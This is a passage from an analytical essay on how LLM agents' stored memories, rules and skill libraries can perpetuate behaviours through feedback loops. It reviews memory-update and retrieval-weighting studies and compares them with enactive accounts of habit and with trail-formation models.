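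Using their logs, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules derived from trajectories in which the agent retrieved a flagged rule were flagged more often than other rules. The largest gap was 55 points, for the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

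They present this only as an association, with good reason. An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks. Those rules, and later rules used on the same kind of task, would then look faulty even if they were all sound. The flag also doesn't show whether a new rule contains the same mistake as the old one. The results don't include the number of rules in each group, so the 55-point gap could be based on very few rules. A direct test would delete a rule known to be wrong but keep the trajectories made under it, as the shop's owner did by accident, and then check whether the agent writes the rule again more often than it does from other trajectories.

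A separate experiment measured the immediate effect of a wrong rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks involving everyday apps and succeeded on 40% with useful written procedures, 23% with none and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It therefore failed about one more task with wrong procedures than with none. The agent may often have ignored the wrong procedures, but it also had little room to do worse because it failed most of the tasks without any.

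### Keeping trajectories but not rules

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose *Anti-Persistence*, a memory that keeps trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each task, the software retrieves similar trajectories, usually up to five. It either shows them to the agent or has the model write guidance from them, depending on what worked for similar tasks before. It discards any guidance after the task.

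The researchers ran three models on three benchmarks, with ten rounds of 50 training tasks each. They then tested the agents on separate tasks with the memory frozen. Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of the test tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored and reused only trajectories, 49.0% for one that stored only rules, and 49.3% for one that stored both.

In a closer comparison, the agents wrote guidance in the same way and differed only in whether they kept it. Keeping it lowered success rates in all four settings. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on the household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. This is good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but not that they reproduce, since an old rule may simply be wrong for a new task.

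Errors can also return despite the remedy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance affects the trajectory even if the software then discards it, and that the agent may later derive the same guidance from that trajectory. In the shop, Anti-Persistence would have prevented the agent from storing the rule, but the refusals would have remained for the agent to imitate.

### Errors that survive rewriting

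Besides adding records, a well-designed memory store summarises them, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions, as Du points out. Many agents therefore reread and rewrite their stored lessons after each batch of tasks.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. When it drew lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The starting accuracy was 100% partly because the puzzles were chosen from those the model had solved, but in ten runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy also fell, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

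The solutions were correct, so the rewriting must have introduced the errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early mistakes anchor later versions of the lessons. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for a model's tendency to keep claims that were already wrong when it rewrites its memory.

Such an error could last even if the agent never acted on it, because the old text leads directly to the new text. This loop is within the memory rather than between memory and behaviour, unless one counts the rewriting itself as behaviour.

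### Preferences that a user supplied

Stored memory can strongly affect an agent's actions even when those actions don't feed back into the memory. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes about a user's private life affect how an agent sets a tool's options in work tasks. In one of their 105 scenarios, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and its memory mentions that the user skims novels. The agent should choose a comprehensive check of the data, but the note may lead it to choose a quick one.

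Eight models each made the same tool call without notes about the user's habits, with neutral notes, and with biased notes that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift. For each scenario, the researchers listed the options that mattered and calculated the share that changed for the worse compared with the call made without such notes. This share was 0.38 to 0.83 with the biased notes, depending on the model, and 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. The researchers call this difference *memory-induced tool-drift*.

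Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, so these figures reflect a worst case and are weak evidence of how often drift occurs in ordinary use. Some notes also shared words with the tool's options. When the researchers moved the notes to other scenarios without shared words, the effect shrank to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41% for GPT-5.4. Drift also occurred with three memory systems that automatically select what to store and retrieve. These systems often dropped the personal context of a remark, so a habit of skimming novels could be stored as a general preference for speed. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes lowered its share of worse settings from 0.50 to 0.33.

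The preference comes from the user. Choosing the quick check doesn't make the user more impatient or add another note about impatience, so the existing note, like a system prompt, doesn't depend on what the agent does.

An agent that records its own work could close this loop. If it saves the catalogue merge, including the quick check, as an example to follow, that example may lead it to choose the quick check for the next merge, even if the user has since deleted the note about novels. The origin of the first trace doesn't matter if the agent's own actions produce the later ones, as with repetition loops that start from pasted text. Dabas and colleagues tested single tool calls, so their experiment does not show whether this happens.

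### A self-description reverted

Some agents are given a file describing their character in every session. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring the original version of this file after an edit also restores the agent's behaviour. The original description told GPT-4.1 mini to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited one told it to be concise and decisive. Under the edited description, the agent interacted with users who favoured speed and confidence, and it chose which interactions to store. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

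A second model judged the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as whether to approve a contract. The score for the decisive style was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the edited description, and 5.4 after the reversal. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The behaviour seems to have survived through records the agent made while behaving that way, but the users' preferences may explain it just as well. An agent with the original description might have stored the same notes about users who like quick answers, and would then have become more decisive too. Separating these explanations would require running the agent through the same interactions under the original description and comparing the results. Tallam describes the experiment as preliminary because it used one family of models and a handful of tasks.

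A follow-up pilot used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and replaced the judge with a measure of the distance between each answer's vector and the original answer's vector. With the edited description alone, GPT-4o mini's answers were 0.153 away from the originals. With the restored description and the memories, they were 0.149 away. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 0.130 and 0.145. Tallam warns that the pilot can't distinguish a lingering effect of the edit from the general effect of extra text in the context, because no condition restored the description and also cleared the memory.

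A deeper problem seems to be that the agent did not write the memories in the pilot. They were 50 short questions and answers about software, prepared in advance and the same whatever the agent did. After the edit to the description was reversed, nothing in the context reflected it, so the context could not have preserved any effect of the edit. The pilot does suggest that unrelated notes can change a model's answers about as much as a new self-description can. Dabas and colleagues' neutral notes control for this kind of effect, and an experiment on an agent's own records needs a similar control.

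### Deleting the record or preventing the action

Deleting everything an agent has stored leaves only the behaviour that the weights and the prompt produce. Deleting one record usually changes the behaviour much less, because the agent may have written other records under the influence of the deleted one. Similarly, in the robot simulations, a well-used path could outlast any single node. A behaviour of this kind depends on a collection of similar records, so a test has to remove all of them.

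Preventing the action stops new records of it but leaves the old ones. After a month without refusals, the records of the earlier refusals involving the kettle, the toaster and the radio would still be in the shop's memory store.

It is still plausible that agents that store and reuse their own actions can sustain a habit through the records it produces. The best evidence that the stored actions matter comes from the experiment that corrected AgentDriver's recorded paths. The evidence is weaker for any particular behaviour, because overall success rates don't show whether records of a specific mistake cause the agent to repeat it. An experiment could settle this by giving an agent the same kind of task over several cycles, once with its own records and once with neutral records of equal length, and counting how often the mistake recurs.

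## Memories and skills that gain influence each time they are retrieved

When an agent acts on its own records, a retrieved record shapes an action, which produces a new record. In some memory systems, each retrieval also makes the same record more likely to be retrieved again, even if the agent writes nothing new.

Suppose the shop's agent has two equally effective procedures for damaged goods. One collects the broken item before sending a new one, and the other sends the new one straight away. If the software gives priority to whichever procedure the agent has used more, the shop may settle on one of them just because it happened to come up first.

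Plain similarity search cannot make a record more influential each time it is retrieved, because searching changes nothing in the store. It compares the new complaint with each record and returns the closest matches. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists BM25, a standard keyword search method, as carrying nothing over from one query to the next. A record may still come up often because many complaints are alike or because the agent has written many similar records, so frequent retrieval is not evidence that each retrieval makes the next more likely.

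### Rules that reward retrieval

Generative Agents, a 2023 system that used language models to simulate human behaviour, ranked memories by recency, importance and relevance. Simsek (2026) explains in *When to Forget* that a model assigned the importance when the system stored a memory, and nothing changed it later. Recency, however, depended on when the agent had last accessed the memory. Of two equally important and relevant notes, the one read yesterday would rank above the one read last month, and reading it again would reset its recency. MemoryBank, also from 2023, gave each memory a strength that depended on recall and faded along a forgetting curve.

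Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, describes a curve of this kind in the author's own memory software for programming agents. The retention of a memory *t* hours after its last access is

R = exp(−t/S)

The strength *S* contains the term 2·log(1 + a), where *a* is the number of accesses. Other terms depend on the memory's importance, how often something has confirmed it, and its emotional salience. Because of the logarithm, each access adds less than the one before. With natural logarithms, the second access adds about 0.8 to *S* and the thirty-first only about 0.06.

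In Bhardwaj's simulation of 30 days of use, facts accessed daily reached a strength of 11.28, compared with 1.69 for facts accessed once. The formula's access term explains a little over half of this difference. The daily facts also had higher importance and three confirmations each, which added to their strength. The simulation fixed the access times in advance, so facts were accessed on schedule however much they had faded. It therefore shows that access strengthens a memory under this rule, but it doesn't test whether a stronger memory is then accessed more often.

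Facts fade very fast in this system. A fact counts as forgotten when its retention falls to 0.05, which takes *S*·log(20) hours, or about three times its strength *S*. A fact used every day for a month has a strength of 11.28, so it would be forgotten 34 hours after its last use. The simulation lists the facts accessed once as deleted, and no search can retrieve a deleted fact.

*CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Each memory has a weight between 0 and 1. In every round the software multiplies the weight by 0.99, and if the memory matches the user's query, it adds 0.2, up to 1. It then ranks the memories by weight times similarity and gives the agent the top few.

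In a test with 14 memories on clearly separate topics, the memories in use had weights of 0.92 to 1.0 after 20 rounds, while the unused ones had fallen to 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. This gap can change which memory the agent sees. An unused memory with a similarity of 0.60 to the query would score 0.49, less than a memory at full weight with a similarity of 0.50.

After 100 rounds of a larger test with overlapping topics, the average gap between used and unused memories was only 0.039. The gap was probably small partly because almost any resemblance counts as a match. In one example, a user asks about Python libraries for web scraping, and a memory about a pet python called Monty gets a match score of 0.31. Lai presents this memory as rejected, but the stated threshold is 0.25, so the rule as written would strengthen it. All the queries and memories were synthetic.

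Lai's rule also lacks a feedback loop. The match depends on the words and meaning of the query and the memory, not on the memory's weight. A memory with more weight is more likely to reach the agent, but reaching the agent does not increase its weight. To create a feedback loop, the software would have to add the 0.2 only to the memories it returned.

### Two equally good skills

As an example of a closed loop, suppose the software picks between the shop's two procedures at random, with the probability of each proportional to one plus the number of times it has been used. Before the first complaint, the odds are even. If the software picks "collect first", the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of that procedure, and if it picks it again, 3 to 1.

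After two complaints there are three possible totals. The agent has used "collect first" twice with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and by symmetry it has used "send first" twice with the same probability. That leaves 1/3 for one use of each. The same holds at every later stage. Any particular sequence with *k* uses of one procedure and *n − k* of the other has probability

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n!/(k! (n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of *k* uses in total is 1/(n + 1), whatever *k* is. After 100 complaints, an even split of 50 to 50 is exactly as likely as 100 to 0. One of the procedures has at least 90 of the 100 uses with probability 22/101, or about 22%. If past uses had no influence, this would practically never happen.

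Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Each procedure's share eventually settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the split after 100 complaints is 80 to 20, the next complaint goes to the leading procedure with probability 81/102, or 79%, so the shares have no tendency to return to one half. The early picks matter most because each later one changes the odds less.

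A shop that looked at its logs after a year might conclude that the agent prefers one procedure. The preference would be real, but neither the model's weights nor the quality of the procedures would explain it. Another agent with the same weights might prefer a different procedure.

How strongly use is rewarded makes a great difference:

| The software picks each skill in proportion to | Long-run shares |
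|---|---|
| A constant | Both approach one half |
| √(1 + past uses) | Both approach one half, more slowly |
| 1 + past uses | They settle at a random point between 0 and 1 |
| (1 + past uses)² | One skill takes over |

In the last case, the skill that the software picks first has a weight of 4 against 1 at the next choice, then 9 against 1, then 16 against 1. The probability that the other skill never gets a turn is

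4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … ≈ 0.54

If the software squares the weights, one of the two skills will eventually receive every further retrieval, even if the other does get a turn. As with repetition loops, this happens because the chances of escape add up to a finite sum. The sum is infinite under the proportional rule, which uses the weights as they are, so neither skill ever drops out for good.

Real systems usually return the highest-scoring records rather than picking at random, and this exaggerates small differences in score. If two procedures match a complaint equally well but one has a slightly higher weight, a system that returns only the top result will choose that one every time. In such a system, a rule that adds only a small bonus for each use could therefore lead one procedure to displace the other completely.

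### When success counts

An agent can also record whether a skill worked. The simplest way to include this in the example is to count only successful uses. If both procedures succeed equally often, this only slows the process down. The successful uses follow the same urn process as before, and each procedure's long-run share still depends on chance.

If one procedure succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%, the better one eventually accounts for nearly all retrievals, but this can take a long time. If we ignore chance, the weaker procedure's weight grows as the two-thirds power of the better one's, because 60/90 = 2/3. When the better procedure reaches a weight of 1,000, after about 1,300 complaints, the weaker one has a weight of 100 and is still used for one complaint in eleven. An unlucky start could delay that point a good deal.

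A success rate, by contrast, doesn't rise just because a procedure is used again. Two procedures that each succeed 80% of the time will both end up with a rate near 0.8, as long as the software keeps trying both. But it may stop trying one of them. Suppose an untried procedure starts with a rate of 0.5 and the software always picks the procedure with the higher rate. The first procedure it tries has an 80% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, there is a 75% chance that its rate stays above 0.5 forever. The software therefore has a 60% chance of never trying the other procedure, even if the other one is better.

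### Skill libraries

A skill library is a memory store of reusable procedures, written as code or instructions. Voyager, an agent from 2023, built an early one as it explored. Libraries have since grown to thousands of entries, too many to fit in the context window at once, so the software has to choose which skills to include, and a skill that is never chosen has no effect on what the agent does.

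Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SE-GoS*, let use influence this choice. They tested their method on SkillsBench, a set of 87 technical tasks, with a library of 1,000 skills. The score was the average share of automatic tests that the agent's work passed. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 46.2% with the whole library in its context and 38.7% when a similarity search chose the skills. Fu and colleagues point out that such a search tends to find the skill that matches the task's description but miss the more basic skills it depends on, such as one that reads the input file.

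Their software arranges the skills in a graph, where a weighted edge between two skills means that one can lead to the other. A search starts from the skills that share words with the task, spreads relevance along the edges in proportion to their weights, and returns the top five. After a batch of tasks, the software updates the weights:

- Whenever the agent used a skill in a trial with reward *r*, every edge leading into that skill gains 0.1 × r, except for edges that mark a harmful pair.
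- If a skill came up for at least two tasks and the agent never used it, the weights of the similarity edges leading into it are halved.

Suppose a starting skill has only two edges, each of weight 0.5 and leading to a different skill. The agent uses one of these skills in five fully successful trials and ignores the other. The first edge rises to 1.0 and the second falls to 0.25, so the used skill now receives 80% of the relevance that spreads from the starting skill, up from 50%.

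These changes to the weights raised the average score from 50.8% to 57.3%, and adding new edges and rewritten descriptions raised it to 59.4%. The benefit carried over to new tasks. When Fu and colleagues updated the graph on 50 tasks and tested it on the other 37, the score was 58.3%, compared with 52.9% for an earlier version of the method whose graph never changes. Rewarding use can therefore help, at least when the reward depends on success.

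Repeating the update did not help further. The score was 52.4% with the unchanging graph, then 59.4%, 59.8% and 54.0% after one, two and three rounds. Fu and colleagues suggest that the later rounds learned from trials in which the previous round's ranking had already determined which skills the agent saw. The new edges would then reflect the software's earlier rankings. The drop is consistent with a loop that entrenches its own ranking, but the number of edges also grew from 863 to 1,502, which might have made the search worse in other ways. The drop of 5.8 points over 174 attempts may also be partly chance, and Fu and colleagues ran no significance tests.

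They recommend applying the update once. If the software follows this advice, use changes the ranking, which then affects what gets used next. But that later use doesn't update the ranking again, so the two don't keep reinforcing each other.

### Compared with the robot's nodes

The nodes that steer Egbert and Barandiaran's robot also fade steadily and recover when the robot returns to them. The rules for memories and skills have similar parts:

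| | Robot node | CAMeR | SuperLocalMemory | SE-GoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1 unit per time unit | 1% of the weight per round | Exponential since the last access | Halved if the skill comes up but goes unused |
| Renewal | Up to 10 units per time unit | 0.2 per match | Clock restarts and strength grows | 0.1 times the reward |
| What triggers renewal | The robot is near the recorded state | A query resembles the memory | The software accesses the memory | The agent uses the skill |
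| Upper limit | Influence stays below 2 | Weight of 1 | Retention of 1 | None |
| Role of success | None | None | None | Scales the renewal |

The closest match in form is between the robot's rule and CAMeR's, since both subtract a little all the time and add more on each return. But they subtract in different ways, with a surprising consequence. A robot node loses the same amount however heavy it is, so only one exact frequency of return keeps its weight level. A CAMeR memory loses 1% of whatever it has, so it settles at a level that reflects how often queries match it. If they match in a fraction *f* of rounds, gains of 0.2*f* balance losses of 0.01*w* at

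w = 20f

A memory that matches one query in 50 will hover around 0.4, and one that matches at least one in 20 will stay near the maximum. This rule creates no sharp line between memories that survive and those that fade.

As with the robot's nodes, fading has an effect only when some memories or edges fade more than others. CAMeR ranks memories against each other, and SE-GoS divides relevance among the edges. If all the CAMeR weights fell by half, the ranking would stay the same.

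The most important difference is what triggers renewal. A robot renews a node by being in the state that node records, which it reaches partly because the nodes steered it there. In CAMeR, the user's query renews the memory, so if a customer keeps asking about Python, the memories about Python stay strong whatever the agent does with them. SuperLocalMemory strengthens a note each time the software's own search retrieves it, even if the agent then ignores it.

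A memory can thus sustain its own retrieval without sustaining any behaviour. This cannot happen with a robot node, because it influences the motors directly. SE-GoS comes closest to the robot, since it rewards a skill only when the agent uses it and weakens the links to skills that are repeatedly retrieved but not useful.

However, SE-GoS multiplies the reward by success, while the robot's equation has no term for success. The robot's nodes grow stronger when it circles the light, whether or not circling helps it. A skill library that rewards success will tend to drop patterns that recur but don't work, which the robot's medium would preserve.

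### Evidence on runaway concentration

In the urn with squared weights, a lead gained by early luck grows into a monopoly. Simsek tested whether something similar happens when success rates influence which memories the software retrieves. The simulation contains 100 memories, each with a fixed true usefulness between 0 and 1. In every episode the software retrieves eight, and the chance of success is their average usefulness plus some noise. Simsek scores each memory by its *Memory Worth*, the success rate of the episodes in which the software retrieved it.

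In one experiment, the score also affected retrieval, so memories with higher scores came up more often. After 10,000 episodes, the ranking by score still agreed closely with the ranking by true usefulness, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.89 when the software retrieved memories uniformly at random. The agreement held even when nothing forced the software to explore. Simsek's explanation is that the loop corrects itself, because a memory with an undeservedly high score comes up more often and fails more often, so its score falls.

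Simsek limits the claim to an unchanging world, one setting for how strongly scores affect retrieval, a uniform pool of memories and 10,000 episodes. The claim also calls for caution because the memories' scores end up within about 0.12 of each other. Each memory contributes only one-eighth of the average that decides success, so a perfect memory retrieved with seven average ones succeeds in only about 56% of episodes, and a useless one in about 44%. Under the usual formula with Simsek's temperature of 3, the best memory would be only about 4% more likely to be retrieved than the worst, or about 45% more likely if the temperature multiplies the scores instead of dividing them.

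So in the long run the software still retrieved memories fairly evenly, and a collapse onto a few of them was never likely. The experiment measured how well the scores ranked the memories but didn't report how concentrated the retrievals became. This makes the experiment weak evidence about a library in which a single skill is enough to complete the task and the top-ranked skill is always used.

A smaller experiment with real text is more informative. The store held 20 sentences, and the software ranked them by a mixture of similarity (60%) and Memory Worth (40%). One sentence about Czechoslovakia led to correct answers for the first 100 episodes and wrong ones after that. Its score fell from about 0.97 at the time of the change to about 0.40 by episode 500 and 0.17 by episode 3,000. The correction probably worked because the software kept retrieving the sentence for its similarity to geography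 questions, so the wrong answers lowered its score.

In the same experiment, a general sentence about Python list methods did not help with reversing a list, but the search usually returned it together with the sentence that did, and both ended with a score of 0.77. In a separate simulation, two memories that were always retrieved together ended with the same score of about 0.49, although one was 18 times as useful as the other. Feedback on success can remove a memory that stops working, but it can also keep a useless memory that is always retrieved with useful ones.

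### Counting in the opposite direction

Hu and colleagues turned the usual rule round and made retrieval count against a memory. Their concern was that a few records come up for question after question and crowd out the ones with the answer. In the simplest version of their method, the software counts how often each record has appeared in the search results, *n*, and multiplies its next score by

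1 − 0.5 × n/(n + 3)

A record keeps 75% of its score after three appearances and 55% after 27. It keeps at least half no matter how often it appears.

The researchers tested the count penalty, which lowers the ranking of records that have come up often, on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with questions about them. With keyword search alone, the top ten results contained 51.94% of the passages needed to answer. Adding the penalty raised this to 53.41%, an improvement that is small but unlikely to be chance (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2 points). The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the penalties among the records, and when they reversed the sign so that frequent records rose in the ranking, keeping the average size of the changes the same. So the gain depended on lowering the particular records that had come up often.

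The penalty doesn't always help. On GroupMem, a test with workplace messages, it lowered the accuracy of three of the five memory systems, including keyword search, which fell from 32.08% to 31.01%. A model trained to choose which records to penalize improved the answers in all 15 comparisons. The LoCoMo results suggest that the simple count doesn't separate records that come up often because people need them from those that come up often when they aren't relevant. The count raised recall by 5.3 points when many competing records had come up before and the right passage had not, but lowered it by 2.9 points when the right passage had itself come up three to nine times.

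This is evidence against promoting records merely for being retrieved, at least with keyword search on LoCoMo. It doesn't show that promotion would reinforce itself. Hu and colleagues counted appearances in the search's original results, before the penalty or bonus changed the order, so promoting a record under the reversed rule couldn't raise its count.

Another of their tests does show how much retrieval history can matter. For each question, the researchers changed only the retrieval counts and kept the store and the search the same. Setting the counts of the irrelevant records in the top ten to 32 raised recall from 51.94% to 57.29%, while setting the counts of the relevant records to 32 lowered it by 29.9 points. Ordinary use would not produce such extremes, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose which counts to change. But the results show that two agents with identical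 records can retrieve very different ones because of what each has retrieved before.

### Measuring entrenchment in a working library

None of these studies measured whether early use entrenches skills in a library that people rely on. Bhardwaj reports that SuperLocalMemory has over 5,000 downloads a month, but its forgetting rule was tested in a simulation. Fu and colleagues followed one graph through three rounds of a benchmark and recorded scores and edges, but not which skills gained retrievals at the expense of others.

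Logs of a single library would be hard to interpret, because records can recur by chance. Hu and colleagues report that in the LoCoMo conversations, 67% to 79% of the records in the top ten had already come up for an earlier question. If the search had drawn passages at random, about 65% of the results would still have been repeats, because the average conversation has only about 590 passages and 154 questions, each with ten results.

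For a better test, the shop could start 20 copies of one agent with the same two procedures and no history, then give them all the same complaints in different random orders. If some copies settled on collecting first and others on sending first, the history of use would have created the preferences. If all 20 settled on the same procedure, the model's dispositions or the search would more likely be the cause. The shop could then reset the counters in half of the copies while leaving both procedures in the library. If a preference depended on the counters, it should disappear in those copies and remain in the others. The logs would have to record both which procedure the software retrieved and which one the agent followed.

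## Whether the traces would disappear if the behaviour stopped

One argument seems to rule out habits, in the enactive sense, in any system that works from stored text. A habit fades unless someone keeps performing it, but stored text lasts whether or not anyone uses it, so a behaviour that rests on stored text can last without further performance. If this argument is sound, repetition loops, personas and agents with memory stores all fail the criterion of precariousness, and no experiment on them could change that.

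The enactive definition of a habit requires that it fade when it is no longer performed. Whether stored text keeps its influence when the behaviour stops is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the medium.

### Precarious or merely fragile

In *Extended Life*, Di Paolo (2008) sets two conditions for precariousness. The processes must run down without the system, even if the physical situation is otherwise equivalent, and the system must enable them rather than merely adjust them. A thermostat only adjusts a boiler, which would keep burning without it. A cell's membrane, by contrast, enables the reactions that repair it, so those reactions stop if the membrane bursts, and the membrane falls apart if they stop.

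The situations being compared must be equivalent because a trace can disappear for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. If someone smashes the disk, the file vanishes, but that is no evidence that the file needed the agent's behaviour. When the shop blocks a behaviour for a month, it has to keep the model, the software and the flow of complaints the same. Let s₁ be the probability that a trace still has its influence after a month in which the behaviour continued, and s₀ the probability after a month in which something prevented it. The trace is precarious if s₁ is high and s₀ is low.

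A trace can be short-lived without depending on the behaviour to preserve it. Suppose some chat software deletes every transcript at the end of the session. The deletion removes the record whether the agent offered a replacement once or forty times, so s₁ and s₀ are both zero. A precarious trace, one that would disappear if the behaviour stopped, can also be very old, like a path across a common that people have walked for centuries.

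*Pregnant Agencies* explains precariousness differently from *Extended Life*. It argues that organisms are precarious less because they decay than because they have to both produce themselves and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings, and too much of either would destroy them. A note in a file doesn't have to do anything like this, but it is hard to see how nail-biting does. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese follow Di Paolo, so his test in *Extended Life* is the fairer one to apply here.

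### Four kinds of stored text

Suppose a model keeps repeating a 20-token sentence in an 8,000-token window, and the software drops the oldest text as new text arrives. Once the window is full, it holds 400 copies. Unless the software protects the original prompt, that has dropped out too, and the copies are the only difference between this model and one with an empty window. Each repetition adds one copy and pushes one out, so the copies remain only because the model keeps writing them. If something makes the model write other text instead, the last copy is gone after 8,000 tokens.

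The loop probably doesn't weaken at a steady rate. After 6,000 tokens of other text, 100 copies remain, and a likely sentence comes close to its highest probability after only a few copies. But the experiments on self-reinforcement measured that probability directly after the last copy, so they are weak evidence of what happens with 6,000 tokens in between.

A context window also loses nothing while the model is idle. Someone could save the conversation, reopen it a year later and get the next copy at once. The simulated robot has the same property, since its nodes lose weight per unit of simulated time and pausing the program pauses their decay, so this alone is no reason to deny that the loop is precarious. In practice, the more serious limitation is that most loops reach the limit on reply length long before they fill a window, and some software summarises old text or refuses to continue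 instead of dropping that text.

An assigned persona is different because the system prompt stays in the window word for word but steers the model less as the conversation grows and the prompt's share of attention falls. Text can therefore last while its influence fades, and the argument against habits in stored text depends on the influence lasting. For the persona to be precarious, though, performing it would also have to counteract the fading. When models played a student with ADHD, the symptoms declined even though the models' earlier in-character replies stayed in the context. On that evidence both s₁ and s₀ are low, and the persona is closer to the deleted transcript than to the path.

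An ordinary database supports the argument, because a similarity search ignores a note's age and use. Newer notes can still crowd out an old one. Suppose the store holds ten notes about collecting broken items, and the owner then stops collections for a month, during which the agent writes 40 notes about refunds. If all 50 notes are equally likely to be the best match and the software returns only the best match, the next complaint has a 20% chance of retrieving a collection note. If the agent had instead passed the month's complaints to the owner and written nothing, the chance would be 100%. So the old practice can lapse, but only if the agent has been writing notes about a rival practice.

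Some memory software deletes notes that go unretrieved, but it can retrieve a note even when the agent doesn't carry out the behaviour. Suppose the shop's software deletes any note that goes 14 days without retrieval, and the owner blocks collections. Customers still complain about broken goods every few days. Each complaint makes the software retrieve the collection note, which resets the clock, although the agent can't act on the note. After a year without a collection, the note is still there. For the note to depend on the behaviour, the software would have to reset the clock only when the agent carries out a collection. It would then delete the note two weeks into the block.

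The claim that stored text lasts even when unused is therefore true of ordinary databases, but false of a window that drops old text and of a store whose deletion rule depends on what the agent does. The argument also has a gap because, as Egbert and Barandiaran point out, a habit is more than its traces. A note could last forever and still belong to a precarious loop if another part of the loop faded with disuse, such as a weight that determines whether the software retrieves the note.

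### Trails that grow over

Di Paolo too counts processes in the environment as part of a habit, so his account doesn't support rejecting all these cases just because the traces are outside the model, in files that other people can read. His example is the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater from a bubble of air trapped by hairs on its abdomen. The bubble takes up fresh oxygen from the water as the insect uses the old. He suggests that the bubble is so closely involved in keeping the insect alive that one might call the living system extended.

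Trails worn by pedestrians show how much an external trace can do. Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár, in *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems*, describe the ground at each spot by a number *G*, the comfort of walking there. For a spot on which *f* people step per day, their rule comes to

dG/dt = (G₀ − G)/T + I · f · (1 − G/Gmax)

The first term is regrowth, which returns the ground towards its natural state G₀, faster when the durability *T* is smaller. The second term is the effect of footprints, each of strength *I*, and it shrinks as the trail approaches its maximum clarity, Gmax.

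With invented numbers, let G₀ be 0, Gmax be 1, I · f be 0.1 per day and *T* be 30 days. The trail settles where wear and regrowth balance, at 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. If people stop walking there, *G* falls to 0.28 after one month and 0.04 after three. If *T* is infinite, nothing grows back, so the trail climbs towards 1 while people use it and stays at whatever level it has reached when they stop. An ordinary database is like the trail without regrowth, because use adds traces that don't fade when use stops. In both cases, it makes no difference whether the trace is inside or outside a body.

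In the simulations, people at first walked straight to their destinations. Then they began to use stretches others had already worn, because walking there was easier, and neighbouring trails merged. Frequently used trails became more attractive, and weathering removed the others. Helbing and his co-authors note that weathering also limits the total length of trail that a given amount of walking can support. Without it, every route anyone had ever taken would remain. The simulated trails resemble a photograph of a real trail system on a campus in Stuttgart, including an unexpected island of grass in the middle. The comparison is by eye, but the resemblance is fairly impressive for a model with only two free parameters.

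*Active Walker Model for the Formation of Human and Animal Trail Systems*, by Helbing, Schweitzer and colleagues, applies the same idea to ants, whose trails are chemical and evaporate. Real ants can remember places and use landmarks. The researchers left these abilities out of the simulated ants to test whether trails would form without them, and trails still formed. Earlier trips could affect later ones only through the chemicals left on the ground. Much the same is true of a language model with fixed weights.

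The ants also use two chemicals. They lay one on the way out, which guides them home, and the other on the way home with food, which guides them out. If no ant brought food home, the second chemical would evaporate even though ants were still setting out. An agent's behaviour might likewise depend on notes written during a different behaviour, in which case blocking only the first behaviour would not make those notes disappear.

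### Decay that an engineer wrote

A better objection is that programmed decay is the wrong kind of decay. Grass regrows because it is a living plant, whereas a memory store deletes a note because somebody wrote a line of code, which they could remove tomorrow.

*Extended Life* offers some support for the view that a deletion rule only imitates regrowth. Di Paolo discusses Bittorio, a ring of simple cells that change state by fixed rules, from the 1991 book that launched the enactive approach. A pattern of activity in such a ring may keep itself going. But Di Paolo argues that if the relevant processes are the rules, they are not precarious, because they would carry on without the pattern. He also holds that precariousness consists in the impermanence of the material, so no purely functional description can capture it, and a deletion rule is a purely functional description.

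The robot's nodes are stored numbers too, and they fade because Egbert and Barandiaran wrote a decay term into an equation. They write that a sensorimotor medium may be plastic, so that it keeps its deformations, or elastic, so that it tends to recover its original shape. They gave their robot a medium that recovers, and they call the result a habit. Anyone who accepts that the robot has a habit has no good reason to deny that a memory store can sustain one merely because an engineer chose its rate of decay.

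A defender of the objection can answer that the simulated robot only represents a habit and doesn't actually circle a lamp, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Egbert and Barandiaran's wording varies on this point. They call the model a proof of concept and an abstraction of habits, and say that its habits share properties with real ones. They concede that it contains no thermodynamics, and claim only that its dynamics are irreversible. Elsewhere they write of the robot's habits without any such qualification.

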